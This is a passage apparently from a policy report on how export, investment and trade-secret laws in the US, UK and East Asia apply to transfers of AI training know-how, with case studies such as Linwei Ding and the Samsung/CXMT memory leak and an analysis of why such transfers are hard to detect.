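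At the end of 2024, METI also began requiring companies to report certain planned technology transfers before signing a contract. The requirement applies when the technology will be used for production abroad, and it initially covered about ten technologies in which Japanese companies are strong, such as ceramic capacitors and carbon fibre. METI discusses the plan with the company and can tell it to apply for a licence. In October 2025, Japan widened a separate control on unlisted goods and technology that might be used in conventional weapons. Neither change is specific to AI training.

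South Korea protects "national core technologies", most of them in manufacturing fields such as memory chips, displays and batteries. A company needs approval to export a core technology it developed with government money and must report other core technology exports in advance. Since July 2025, prosecutors have only had to prove that someone who leaked a core technology knew it would be used abroad, not that they intended it to be. A 2022 law on strategic industries also lets companies sign agreements with key specialists restricting their moves to foreign competitors.

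The core-technology list does not appear to include training language models. Kim thinks South Korea's controls on strategic technology are also unclear about AI. If a Korean engineer uses chips in an American data centre over the internet, lawyers could disagree about whether the engineer has provided controlled technology, and the American and Korean authorities might reach different conclusions.

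Taiwan controls travel more directly. People who work on a national core technology with enough government funding need approval to visit mainland China, both during that work and for three years after they leave it. The list of core technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres or below but, as far as is known, not AI training. Taiwan also punishes people who take core technologies for any foreign country's benefit. In August 2025, prosecutors used this law against three people accused of taking secrets from the chipmaker TSMC, one of whom had moved to a Japanese equipment company.

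A different Taiwanese rule is more likely to affect an AI partnership. Companies need government permission for technical cooperation with mainland firms, including licensing them know-how or software, even if the technology is not on the core list. A contract licensing a Taiwanese developer's training code to a Shanghai company would probably need permission. Lending the company an engineer without licensing anything would be harder to classify, both under this rule and under China's registration duty.

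| Rules | What triggers them | Permission | Main penalties | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US arms rules | Helping a foreign person with a defense article, or training foreign forces | State Department approval, usually of an agreement | 20 years in prison and $1 million a violation, or civil fines above $1.2 million | Military systems only |
| US Part 810 | Helping a foreign nuclear programme | General or specific authorisation from the Energy Department | 10 years in prison, or life if the person meant to give a foreign country an advantage | No |
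| EU regulation | Help with listed items for a prohibited use | National authorisation | Set by each country | Only if linked to a listed item and a prohibited use |
| Japan | Giving listed technology to a non-resident or a resident under foreign influence | METI licence | 10 years in prison for the gravest cases, and fines of up to 1 billion yen for companies | Mostly not |
| South Korea | Exporting a national core technology | Approval or advance report | At least 3 years in prison and up to 6.5 billion won for leaks abroad | Apparently not |
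| Taiwan | Taking core technology abroad, or visiting mainland China after working on it | Approval for the visit | 5 to 12 years in prison for taking secrets, and fines of up to NT$10 million for unapproved visits | Apparently not, though technical cooperation needs permission |

### Could AI have a rule like Part 810?

The largest gap in the EAR is that they do not cover ordinary help for companies that are not on any list. A rule modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear controls would close this gap. Officials would control help by destination, so they would not have to decide which data mixtures are sensitive. They could exempt close allies with a general authorisation. The rule could also cover recruiters like Ho.

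Civilian uses do not by themselves rule out controls on training skill, since nuclear controls applied to Ho's work even though his client built civilian power stations. But nuclear officials can control civilian help because a reactor is a large, visible installation and inspectors can measure the material it uses and produces. A general-purpose model can serve both civilian and military users, so an official reviewing an application to help train one would have little to judge it by except the customer's name.

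A bigger problem is that many people know how to train models. They work in companies and universities around the world, and many publish. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose affiliations are known had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and an American rule could not stop them from teaching one another. In the United States, the rule could restrict conversations between colleagues, because AI companies employ many people from countries that would not be on the approved list. Companies could fairly easily copy the nuclear plants' confidentiality agreements and reports, but not their access checks, because no government agency vets the staff of AI companies in the same way.

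A rule would also have to allow for how quickly engineers need help during a training run. Under Part 810, the Energy Department has 45 days to approve advice on the safe operation of certain foreign reactors, and 48 hours to object to help in a radiological emergency. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days. A team whose training loss has just jumped can't wait even 48 hours, so a company would have to get permission for the whole project before it began. The licence would need to state clearly whether the engineers may help when something goes wrong.

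A narrower rule would be easier to run. The government could require permission only for hands-on help with training on a very large cluster, given to a company headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo. It could borrow the threshold of 12 million TPP from the BIS rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million TPP, so the help Nvidia allegedly gave the company would have needed permission. A university group with 100 such chips would be far below the threshold, and published papers could stay exempt.

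This would suit chip makers and developers with formal support contracts, since they usually know how large a customer's cluster is. An independent consultant giving advice over the phone might not know, and a customer could ask for the advice before building the cluster. The customer could also hire a French or Canadian engineer who had never worked in the United States, unless other governments adopted a similar rule.

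## What can investment and trade-secret law do about joint ventures?

One US rule, known as Part 850, does cover civilian AI partnerships with unlisted Chinese companies, but it applies to investment, not advice. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury Department has banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and required investors to report others. The rule explicitly includes joint ventures.

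Treasury controls investment partly because of the know-how that comes with it. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which introduced the rules, argues that American investments also bring "intangible benefits", such as managerial assistance and access to talent networks. Treasury included joint ventures because they give an American partner the opportunity and incentive to pass these benefits on.

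### Which ventures count

Part 850 applies to American citizens, green-card holders, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States, even on a short visit. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign subsidiary it controls from making a deal that would be illegal for the parent.

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) covers a joint venture "wherever located" if two conditions hold. The partner must be from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or be at least half owned by people or companies from there. The American side must also know, when it joins, that the venture will carry out or plans to carry out a listed activity, such as developing certain AI systems. An American developer and a Chinese telecommunications group could therefore not avoid the rule by putting such a venture in Abu Dhabi, even if the group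 had never worked on AI before.

Treasury declined to define "joint venture" and relies on the ordinary meaning, in which two parties contribute capital or assets and share profits and losses. It did not adopt one commenter's proposal to count only ventures that create a new legal entity, so a contractual venture, in which the partners split profits without setting up a firm, could also count.

The American partner is responsible for what it would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", but it does not have to monitor the venture after the deal. If the partners set out to build a small shopping assistant and decide two years later to train a frontier model, the original deal stays outside the rules as long as the American partner had no reason to expect the change. Buying more shares at that point would be a new transaction.

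### Reporting and banning

The treatment of an AI venture depends on how much computing goes into its system and what the system is for.

| The venture's AI system | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| Designed only, or intended, for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Reported |
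| Designed for possible military, intelligence or surveillance use, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Reported |
| Anything else | No duty |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, so an American company could form a venture to train a similar model for civilian use and would only have to report it. Jais, the Arabic and English model trained in California for G42, took about 3 × 10²² by the same method of counting, so an American company could have trained it with a Chinese partner without reporting it.

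The count sometimes includes computing done by other developers. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that if developers transfer knowledge from one model to another, they must add together the computing used to train both. If a venture uses 5 × 10²³ operations to train its own model on the answers of another company's model that took 2 × 10²⁵, the total is above the threshold for a ban. The venture may not know how much computing the other company used.

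It is unclear whether a Chinese partner's presence on the Entity List is enough to ban a joint venture. The regulations ban a deal that would otherwise only have to be reported if the "relevant joint venture" is on the list, and a newly formed venture would not be. Treasury's FAQ instead refers to the "covered foreign person", a term that the regulations extend to the Chinese partner. A cautious company would treat a venture with a listed partner as banned.

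Reporting does not let officials stop a deal, because the investor can file up to 30 days after completion and Treasury acknowledges receipt without reviewing investments case by case. According to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), Treasury received about 100 reports on chips and AI combined in the programme's first 21 months, from parties that included venture capital firms, investment banks and individual entrepreneurs. For a banned deal, Treasury can force the investor to sell and can seek a fine of up to twice the deal's value or $368,136 (the figure when the rules came out), whichever is greater.

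If the rules had existed in 2016, AMD would probably have had to report its Chinese processor ventures because they designed chips, but it could still have gone ahead with them.

### Does a support contract escape?

A support contract with no equity normally falls outside Part 850. Treasury says in its published answers that technology licensing and consulting contracts are outside the programme unless they meet the definition of a covered transaction or the parties use them to evade the rules. The help that Nvidia allegedly gave DeepSeek would therefore be outside Part 850 today if it was ordinary customer support.

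The form of payment can determine whether the investment rules apply. If a Chinese laboratory paid an American developer in share options for two years of debugging, the developer would acquire a contingent equity interest, which the rules treat as an investment. If the two companies pooled engineers and equipment and split the profits and losses from the resulting model, the contract might itself be a joint venture. A fixed fee would create neither an equity interest nor a joint venture, even if the engineers taught the laboratory the same things.

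The exception for evasion could cover some support contracts, depending on motive. If the partners plan a venture, learn from their lawyers that it would be illegal, and sign a support contract the next week for the same engineers to train the same model, Treasury could reasonably call that evasion. It would have a much weaker case against a company that had offered only support from the start.

Secondments are mostly outside the rules as well. An American can work at a company that receives a restricted investment, or at one that makes it, but an American with executive authority at a foreign company may not use that authority to approve an investment that an American could not legally make. An American engineer on loan to a laboratory in Shanghai could spend a year improving its training code, but one who became its chief technology officer would have to stay out of some decisions to buy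 other Chinese AI companies.

### The 2026 proposal

Congress put the programme into statute in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the defence authorisation act signed on 18 December 2025. The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered, and Venezuela while the Maduro regime is in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered.

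Treasury proposed regulations under the act on 22 October 2026. They would replace the graded treatment of AI with a ban on investing in any covered company that develops any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). A venture with a Chinese partner to build something like Jais would presumably go from needing no report to being illegal. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial ones, such as stock purchases.

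Treasury is giving up the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. The arithmetic supports this. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model as capable as V3 would need only about 9 × 10²² operations two years later, just under the reporting threshold. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, but slower improvement would only delay the problem.

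Two other changes would matter for partnerships. The new rules would cover a company whose management a Chinese person can direct by contract, even without owning shares. They would also consider where a company does its main business, wherever it is formally headquartered. Rhodium Group links the second change to Manus. After Manus had moved to Singapore, Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American venture capital firm Benchmark.

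The proposed COINS Act restrictions still target investment. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, reports that they would not cover deals in which drug companies license products from China. If AI licences get the same treatment, a flat ban on joint ventures would give companies a stronger reason to use licences and support contracts, which can transfer just as much know-how.

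The ban would also apply regardless of which way the know-how flows. An American developer could not form a joint venture to learn DeepSeek's methods, while a French competitor could. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly because of such imbalances.

Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then, Part 850 and its thresholds remain in force.

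### When the foreign partner buys in

If a foreign partner instead invests in the American developer, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may review the deal. CFIUS, a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review any transaction that could give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review smaller stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor gains a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to non-public technical information.

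Critical technology mostly means technology on the export-control lists, so ordinary training methods would not qualify. A chatbot company might still come under the rules because it holds users' personal data.

CFIUS has limited power over joint ventures. It can review one if a partner contributes an American business that the foreign side could then control. A developer's Californian data-centre division would probably meet this test, but a software licence and the time of six engineers alone probably would not, because they are not a business.

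Where CFIUS does have power, it can set very specific conditions. Suppose the foreign telecommunications group wanted to buy 15 per cent of the developer and take a board seat. CFIUS could allow the purchase on condition that the group had no access to source code, weights or training logs. It could also require the developer to get approval before the group's engineers visited, keep secondees off the training team and pay an outside auditor to check the access records. These conditions can protect EAR99 know-how that the group could otherwise receive without a licence.

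CFIUS can also force a US company out of a joint venture abroad. In 2020 it required Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of powered exoskeletons, to leave a venture in China that was going to use its technology. The Chinese partners had also agreed to buy shares in Ekso, which probably gave CFIUS jurisdiction. Without that share purchase, the technology might have gone to China with no CFIUS review.

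Congress considered closing this gap in a 2017 bill to reform CFIUS. The bill would have let CFIUS review deals in which an American critical-technology company contributed intellectual property and related support to a foreign partner, through a joint venture or another arrangement. IBM and other companies objected, and in 2018 Congress dropped the provision in favour of stronger export controls. The Commerce Department has since added few controls that cover training know-how.

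### Blocking a licence in Manchester

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the British government screen a licence even when nobody buys a company. The government first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. These sensors have a small processor in every pixel, so they can analyse an image without sending it to a separate computer. The licence would have let the Chinese company develop, make and sell products based on them.

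The government said the technology could have civilian and military uses and might help build capabilities that threatened British security. It explained little else in its public notice, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the risk was. The order applied to the licence and did not stop Manchester's researchers from publishing papers about the sensors.

The act allowed this because it covers assets as well as companies. Assets include "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. The government can intervene when somebody gains the right to use such an asset or to control how others use it. A licence from a London developer letting a company in Shanghai use its unpublished training code would fit this description well, though the government would still need to identify a risk to national security.

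A support contract is harder to fit under investment law. If it gave the company a right to use the developer's secret methods, officials could treat it much like a licence. But if it promised only 500 hours of an engineer's time, officials would have to argue that the company had gained a right over an asset, when it might have received only advice.

### When the owner has not agreed

Trade-secret law protects the owner of information against people who take or use it without permission. In the United States, information qualifies if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. A data recipe, a log of failed runs or a method for recovering from chip failures could qualify. The owner can sue, and the government can prosecute the most serious cases.

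Trade-secret law does not help a government that objects to a transfer the owner wants to make. AMD's designs were valuable secrets, but AMD had agreed to license them, so nobody had stolen anything. A developer in a joint venture can sue if its partner uses the code for a purpose the contract forbids, but it may choose not to, perhaps because the partner is an important customer. Even an owner willing to sue cannot stop departing staff from using their general skill, or a competitor from discovering the same method independently.

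#### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material into a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection.

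The files described the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs large models, including Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work on one job. They put in writing something close to the know-how an experienced cluster team would bring to a joint venture.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and improving on Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

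Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the act will benefit a foreign government. The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had let thousands of employees see them. A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. He was then awaiting sentencing and faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

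The verdict shows that written training know-how can be a trade secret even when a large company shares it widely among its engineers. It is much weaker evidence that the files would have let Shanghai Zhisuan build a comparable system. Prosecutors did not have to prove that, and there appears to be no public evidence that the company built one. If Google had willingly given the same files to a joint venture with Ding's company, prosecutors would have had no theft to charge and would have had to rely on export or investment law.

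### Which law covers which deal

The table covers know-how going from the United States to a Chinese partner. In every row, the EAR can require a licence if the technology is controlled or if the recipient or use is restricted. The rules on weapons and nuclear assistance can also apply if the assistance is in those fields.

| Arrangement | Investment law | Trade-secret law |
|---|---|---|
| Equity joint venture | Part 850 requires a report or bans the deal, depending on the AI system. CFIUS can act if the partner also gains control of, or certain rights in, an American business | Only if the partner exceeds what the owner allowed |
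| Licence alone | Ordinarily none in the United States, though Britain can screen licences of assets linked to it | Only if the licensee exceeds the licence |
| Support contract for a fee | None, unless the parties use it to evade Part 850 | Only if the customer misuses secrets it receives |
| Secondment | None for technical work, unless CFIUS has imposed conditions on the companies | Only if the secondee takes or uses secrets without permission |
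| Theft | None | Criminal charges and civil claims |

Most partnerships combine several of these arrangements, so the partners can drop the one that causes legal trouble and keep the rest. If an American developer gave up its shares in a Shanghai venture but kept licensing the code and lending engineers for a fee, Part 850 would usually not apply to the new arrangement, even though the venture's staff could keep learning from the same people.

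## Why are transfers of know-how hard to detect?

All of these laws depend on somebody noticing the transfer, which is much easier with chips than with know-how. A server has serial numbers and appears in customs records, and an inspector can visit the data centre to see whether it is still there. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks on exported goods and their users in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

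Transfers of know-how are harder to detect than shipments of chips because they leave investigators less to look for. Chips can still be diverted. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. But in such a case, investigators can look for the servers.

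| Question | Server | Shared training log | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was it? | Serial and model numbers | The file, if a copy survives | Usually only what the speakers remember |
| Did it cross a border? | Customs and shipping records | Access records, if the company keeps them | Call records, which show who spoke and for how long |
| Where is it now? | In one data centre | Possibly in many places | In people's heads |
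| Can the owner get it back? | Yes | Only the copies it knows about | No |

Suppose engineers from the American developer and the foreign telecommunications group speak every Tuesday for a year. An inspector could learn from their calendars that about 50 calls took place, but not whether the engineers discussed DeepSeek's published report or the American developer's secret data recipe.

### Licence applications

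BIS sees transfers of know-how most clearly when a company applies for a licence, because the company must name the technology, the recipient and the purpose. For a deemed export, the company must also supply the recipient's CV, visa type and list of publications, according to *Export Controls* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

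BIS seems to follow its own rules when it reviews licence applications. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) examined a random sample of 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS had approved for exports to China over five years, and found none that BIS should have refused under the regulations. But the sample could not include companies that never applied. Some of those companies did not need a licence, since most training know-how does not require one, while others may have misunderstood or ignored the rules.

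BIS also receives no licence applications for one important kind of release, because it chose to exempt deemed exports from the licence requirement for advanced-chip technology. Its officials decided that access to foreign talent outweighed the security risk. They told auditors that they relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking who could see the technology, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023).

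The auditors did not dispute the decision, but they objected that BIS had no programme to test whether those systems worked. In August 2024 BIS agreed to act and said it planned more outreach to the companies. BIS can use outreach to remind companies of the rules, but it can't learn from outreach who has opened which files.

The licensing system has also slowed. BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) links the delays to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day benchmark set by law. Still, a company expecting a two-month wait has more reason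 to persuade itself that it doesn't need a licence, and BIS would then not hear about the transfer.

### The visa form

An American employer that wants to hire a foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for specialised jobs, must state on its petition whether it needs an export licence to release its technology to the engineer. If it does, it must also state that it will obtain the licence before giving the engineer access (Buchalter, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, 2026).

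An employer hiring a training engineer can usually answer truthfully that no licence is needed, because most training know-how is EAR99. The immigration service then learns nothing about what the engineer will be taught. The employer also fills in the form before the job starts, when it may not know which projects the engineer will join. The petition is not required for a trainee who comes for two weeks as a business visitor, or for an American who flies abroad to teach.

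GAO reported in 2011 that the United States had approved about 1.05 million specialist visas in technical fields for people from 13 "countries of concern" between fiscal 2004 and 2009. Over the same period, BIS issued deemed-export licences covering about 3,200 people from those countries, or one person for every 330 visas. Many of the visa holders would have worked only with technology that needed no licence, so the gap does not measure illegal transfers. But Commerce had not tried to find out how many of them needed a licence.

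In fiscal 2001, Commerce screened about 54,000 visa applications from overseas and referred about 160 to its field offices. In fiscal 2009, it screened 150 and referred one. Officials told GAO that following specific leads produced better investigations, but gave no documents to support this. Their choice to screen fewer applications is understandable, as mass screening had produced only about three referrals per thousand.

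Commerce also did little to check on companies that had obtained licences. GAO had recommended in 2002 that Commerce monitor whether these companies obeyed the security conditions of their licences. Commerce set up a programme in fiscal 2006 and ended it after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. Its staff were sometimes unsure who needed a licence. On their advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before it told the agency that it did not need to apply.

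GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) criticised Commerce for choosing which universities to contact about deemed exports without analysing which were most at risk. In 2023 a senior BIS official told the Inspector General's auditors that BIS had carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reviews, but the auditors did not check this. Both reviews are about foreigners in the United States, so carrying out every recommendation would still not help BIS detect know-how shared with people abroad, such as on a video call to Shanghai.

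### Contracts, visits, audits and whistleblowers

An official who reads a collaboration agreement can see whether it includes source code, how many hours of support the developer promised and who owns the results, but not how the engineers later interpret a phrase like "reasonable assistance". Officials never see most support contracts. The Treasury receives reports on some investments and CFIUS examines some purchases, but no US agency routinely collects ordinary contracts for help with AI training.

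An inspector is unlikely to be in the room when a training run fails and a seconded engineer explains what to do, because a site visit covers only a few hours of a year-long secondment. During the visit, the inspector can count the chips and ask who has access to them. If the engineer is at a desk in the data centre, the inspector can also confirm that the posting is real.

A company's own auditors can see much more. They might find from a shared repository's records that a partner's engineer opened a folder of failed experiments unrelated to the project. That would be good evidence that the engineer had access to the files, but not that the engineer understood them. The auditors would still miss anything the engineers said aloud. A company that is happy to teach its partner also has little reason to pay auditors to look for excessive teaching.

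A colleague who heard the engineers' advice on a call can reveal things that no record contains. But the colleague would have to realise that the advice needed a licence, which even export lawyers may find hard to judge, and be willing to risk their job by reporting it. Investigators would then need other evidence, because the colleague might have misunderstood the advice or might hold a grudge. Officials sometimes find out by luck, as when a Defense Department analyst read about Loral's rocket review in a trade newspaper.

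### What BIS has penalised

BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. A few large cases can account for most of a rise like this. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million.

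Most of the big chip cases involved goods. Applied Materials sold chipmaking machines to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which is on the Entity List. SMIC appears in almost every recent BIS chip case that Kharon reviewed. In a smaller case, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid a $500,000 penalty for sending 5,697 silicon wafers to another Chinese company on the list. Investigators could count the wafers and value them at $17.1 million.

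The Cadence case comes closest to a transfer of know-how, because the company pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that involved chip design technology as well as hardware and software. But the technology went to listed companies alongside products that somebody had to sell and deliver.

Penalties for deemed exports have been much smaller. GAO found that Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for them between fiscal 2004 and 2009, less than 1 per cent of what Applied Materials alone agreed to pay. BIS does not appear to have published any penalty for advice on training an AI model. The simplest explanation is that most such advice is legal, but companies may also rarely give it to restricted parties, or BIS may rarely find out when they do.

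### Samsung's memory recipe

A series of prosecutions in South Korea gives a rare view of how such cases come to light. The prosecutions concern ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016 that makes DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Prosecutors say CXMT built its business on a manufacturing process that Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing. According to their account, reported by Yang for Reuters, a researcher leaving Samsung for CXMT copied hundreds of steps by hand, and CXMT then reconstructed the process from the notes and adapted it to its own equipment. Samsung and CXMT declined to comment.

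The researcher made the notes in September 2016, but investigators found evidence of the leak only in 2022, while looking into a different one. 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, relays a report from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo that investigators had seized servers in a case about chipmaking equipment and found a presentation file on them with photographs of Samsung's process recipe, which sets out the machines, order and conditions for making the chip.

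*How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) dates the investigation to January 2024 instead. A Seoul court had already ordered the arrest of two suspects the month before, so January may be when prosecutors widened the investigation. CXMT began mass production in 2023, and prosecutors announced charges against ten people in December 2025.

The prosecutors have strong evidence that Samsung's recipe reached CXMT. They used handwriting analysis to identify the person who had copied it, and Diep Anh reports a 98.2 per cent match between the two companies' documents. The method used to calculate that figure is unclear, and some steps may be common to all memory makers. But the recipe has more than 600 steps, so engineers working from memory would struggle to reproduce it so closely.

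One defendant, a former Samsung manager named Jeon, denied everything at his trial and was sentenced to seven years in prison in April 2026. On appeal he apologised and testified that he was 100 per cent sure CXMT's recipe was Samsung's. He inferred this mainly from CXMT's spending. In 2018 the company had committed 1.5 trillion won to what the industry calls a one-pass investment, and Jeon thought no company would do that without a recipe that was certain to work.

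The strength of this inference depends on what "one-pass" means, and Korean reporters disagree. 채 describes it as ordering all the equipment for a factory's target capacity at once, which would suggest great confidence. But *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형* (진, 2026) describes it as installing the minimum equipment for trial production, which a company might do while still unsure. Jeon also had a reason to please the court.

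Most of the other defendants say they did not know the recipe was stolen. They argue that former Samsung engineers developed CXMT's process by pooling their experience and memories. This defence is hard to disprove in any one person's case, because some of what experienced engineers bring to a new job is their own skill.

Prosecutors have also had trouble linking individuals to particular files. On 3 December 2026 they sought a ten-year prison sentence for Lee, who worked on the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Lee's lawyer replied that no email, message, transfer record or file property showed that Lee had received, edited or checked any of the files. The prosecutors relied on Jeon, who testified that he had never heard of anyone else reviewing Lee's part of the recipe. The court plans to rule on 17 February 2027.

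Investigators of an AI partnership would probably have less evidence than in the Samsung case. Samsung considered itself a victim, but a developer that had willingly taught its partner would have no complaint. Samsung's recipe was also a long document that investigators could compare line by line with another, while an AI team changes its methods from one run to the next and may never write down why.

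### Working backwards from the model

If nobody saw the transfer, investigators might try to infer it from what the recipient can do. Korean prosecutors made a similar inference about damage when they used changes in global market share to estimate that Samsung lost about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*. The estimate is too high if CXMT would have won some of those customers through its own work.

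Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai raises its chip utilisation from 25 to 35 per cent in three months. An American developer may have helped, but the laboratory's engineers could also have followed DeepSeek's published methods or solved the problem themselves. If the laboratory's model also gives better answers, distillation might explain that improvement. The rise in utilisation is compatible with all of these explanations, so it is little help in choosing between them.

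Matching code is better evidence. Two engineers solving the same problem may write similar functions, but they are unlikely to misspell the same word in a comment and leave in the same unused lines. If both companies' private code contains such details, one company probably copied from the other or both copied from somebody else. Investigators would first have to rule out open-source software and AI coding assistants, which can give two customers much the same code. Even then, the match would not show who passed on the code, when, or whether the owner had agreed. Investigators also need access to both companies' private code to look for a match.

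A matching setting is much weaker evidence of a transfer. If two teams both reserve 20 of a chip's processing units for communication, they may have read the same DeepSeek report.

Comparing two models' weights can show that somebody copied a file. Training normally starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they have the same design. If large parts of two models' weights are nearly identical, one team almost certainly started from the other's model, or both started from the same third one. Such a match can be legal, because many companies build on open weights. If a team learned a method from another team's engineers and then trained its own model from scratch, its weights would be entirely different, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the transfer.

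A model's answers are the weakest evidence that know-how was transferred. A model might repeat another model's unusual mistakes or give that model's name as its own. Training on the other model's outputs (distillation) can cause this, but so can training on ordinary web pages, many of which now contain chatbot answers. Neither involves contact between engineers. Help with running a cluster may leave no trace in the answers, because it mostly changes how fast a model learns rather than what it learns.

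The best evidence would usually be records made at the time. A team that developed a method itself should have months of failed attempts in its experiment logs. If the finished method appears in its code the day after a visit from another company's engineers, with no earlier attempts, the visit is a likely source, but so is any paper on the method published that week. Even a company's internal records can leave the source unclear, since the phrases about training that the House committee's chairman quoted from Nvidia's records also appear in DeepSeek's public report.

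### Screening for rare cases

Officials could use weak signs like these only to decide whom to investigate. Improper exchanges are probably rare, so many of the people flagged would probably have done nothing wrong. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose companies report 10,000 technical exchanges with foreign partners in a year and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are improper. A screening test catches 80 per cent of the improper exchanges and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the proper ones:

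improper exchanges flagged = 100 × 0.80 = 80

proper exchanges flagged = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of flags that are right = 80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

About six out of seven flags are false alarms, although the test sounds accurate, and it also misses 20 improper exchanges. If an investigator needed a week for each flag, the 575 flags would occupy about 12 people for a year, and ten of them would be investigating companies that had done nothing wrong.

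The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common improper exchanges are. If only 0.1 per cent of exchanges were improper, fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be right. If 1 per cent were improper, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the share of correct flags to about 45 per cent.

Officials could also apply a second test to the 575 flagged exchanges. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would flag 64 improper exchanges and about 25 proper ones, so 72 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But the two tests together would miss 36 of the 100 improper exchanges. Their mistakes would probably be related, since the same things might trigger both, such as a Chinese partner or a very large cluster.

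Officials do not know the real value of any of these numbers. To measure a test's accuracy, they would need a large sample of exchanges in which they already knew what the engineers had said.

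## What safeguards can a partnership use, and what do stricter rules cost?

Officials rarely learn what engineers tell one another, so the partners have to provide most of the protection themselves. The American developer can choose what to show the foreign telecommunications group's staff, record which files they open and take back its laptops at the end, but it can't make them forget what they have learned.

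### Technology control plans

Companies usually begin with a technology control plan, a document that sets out who may see a technology and how the organisation will keep it from everyone else. BIS recommends one for any organisation that has controlled technology and either employs foreign nationals or often meets them, according to guidance reproduced by the NNSA, the US nuclear-security agency. The plan should cover physical security, information security, staff screening, management's commitment, training and self-evaluation.

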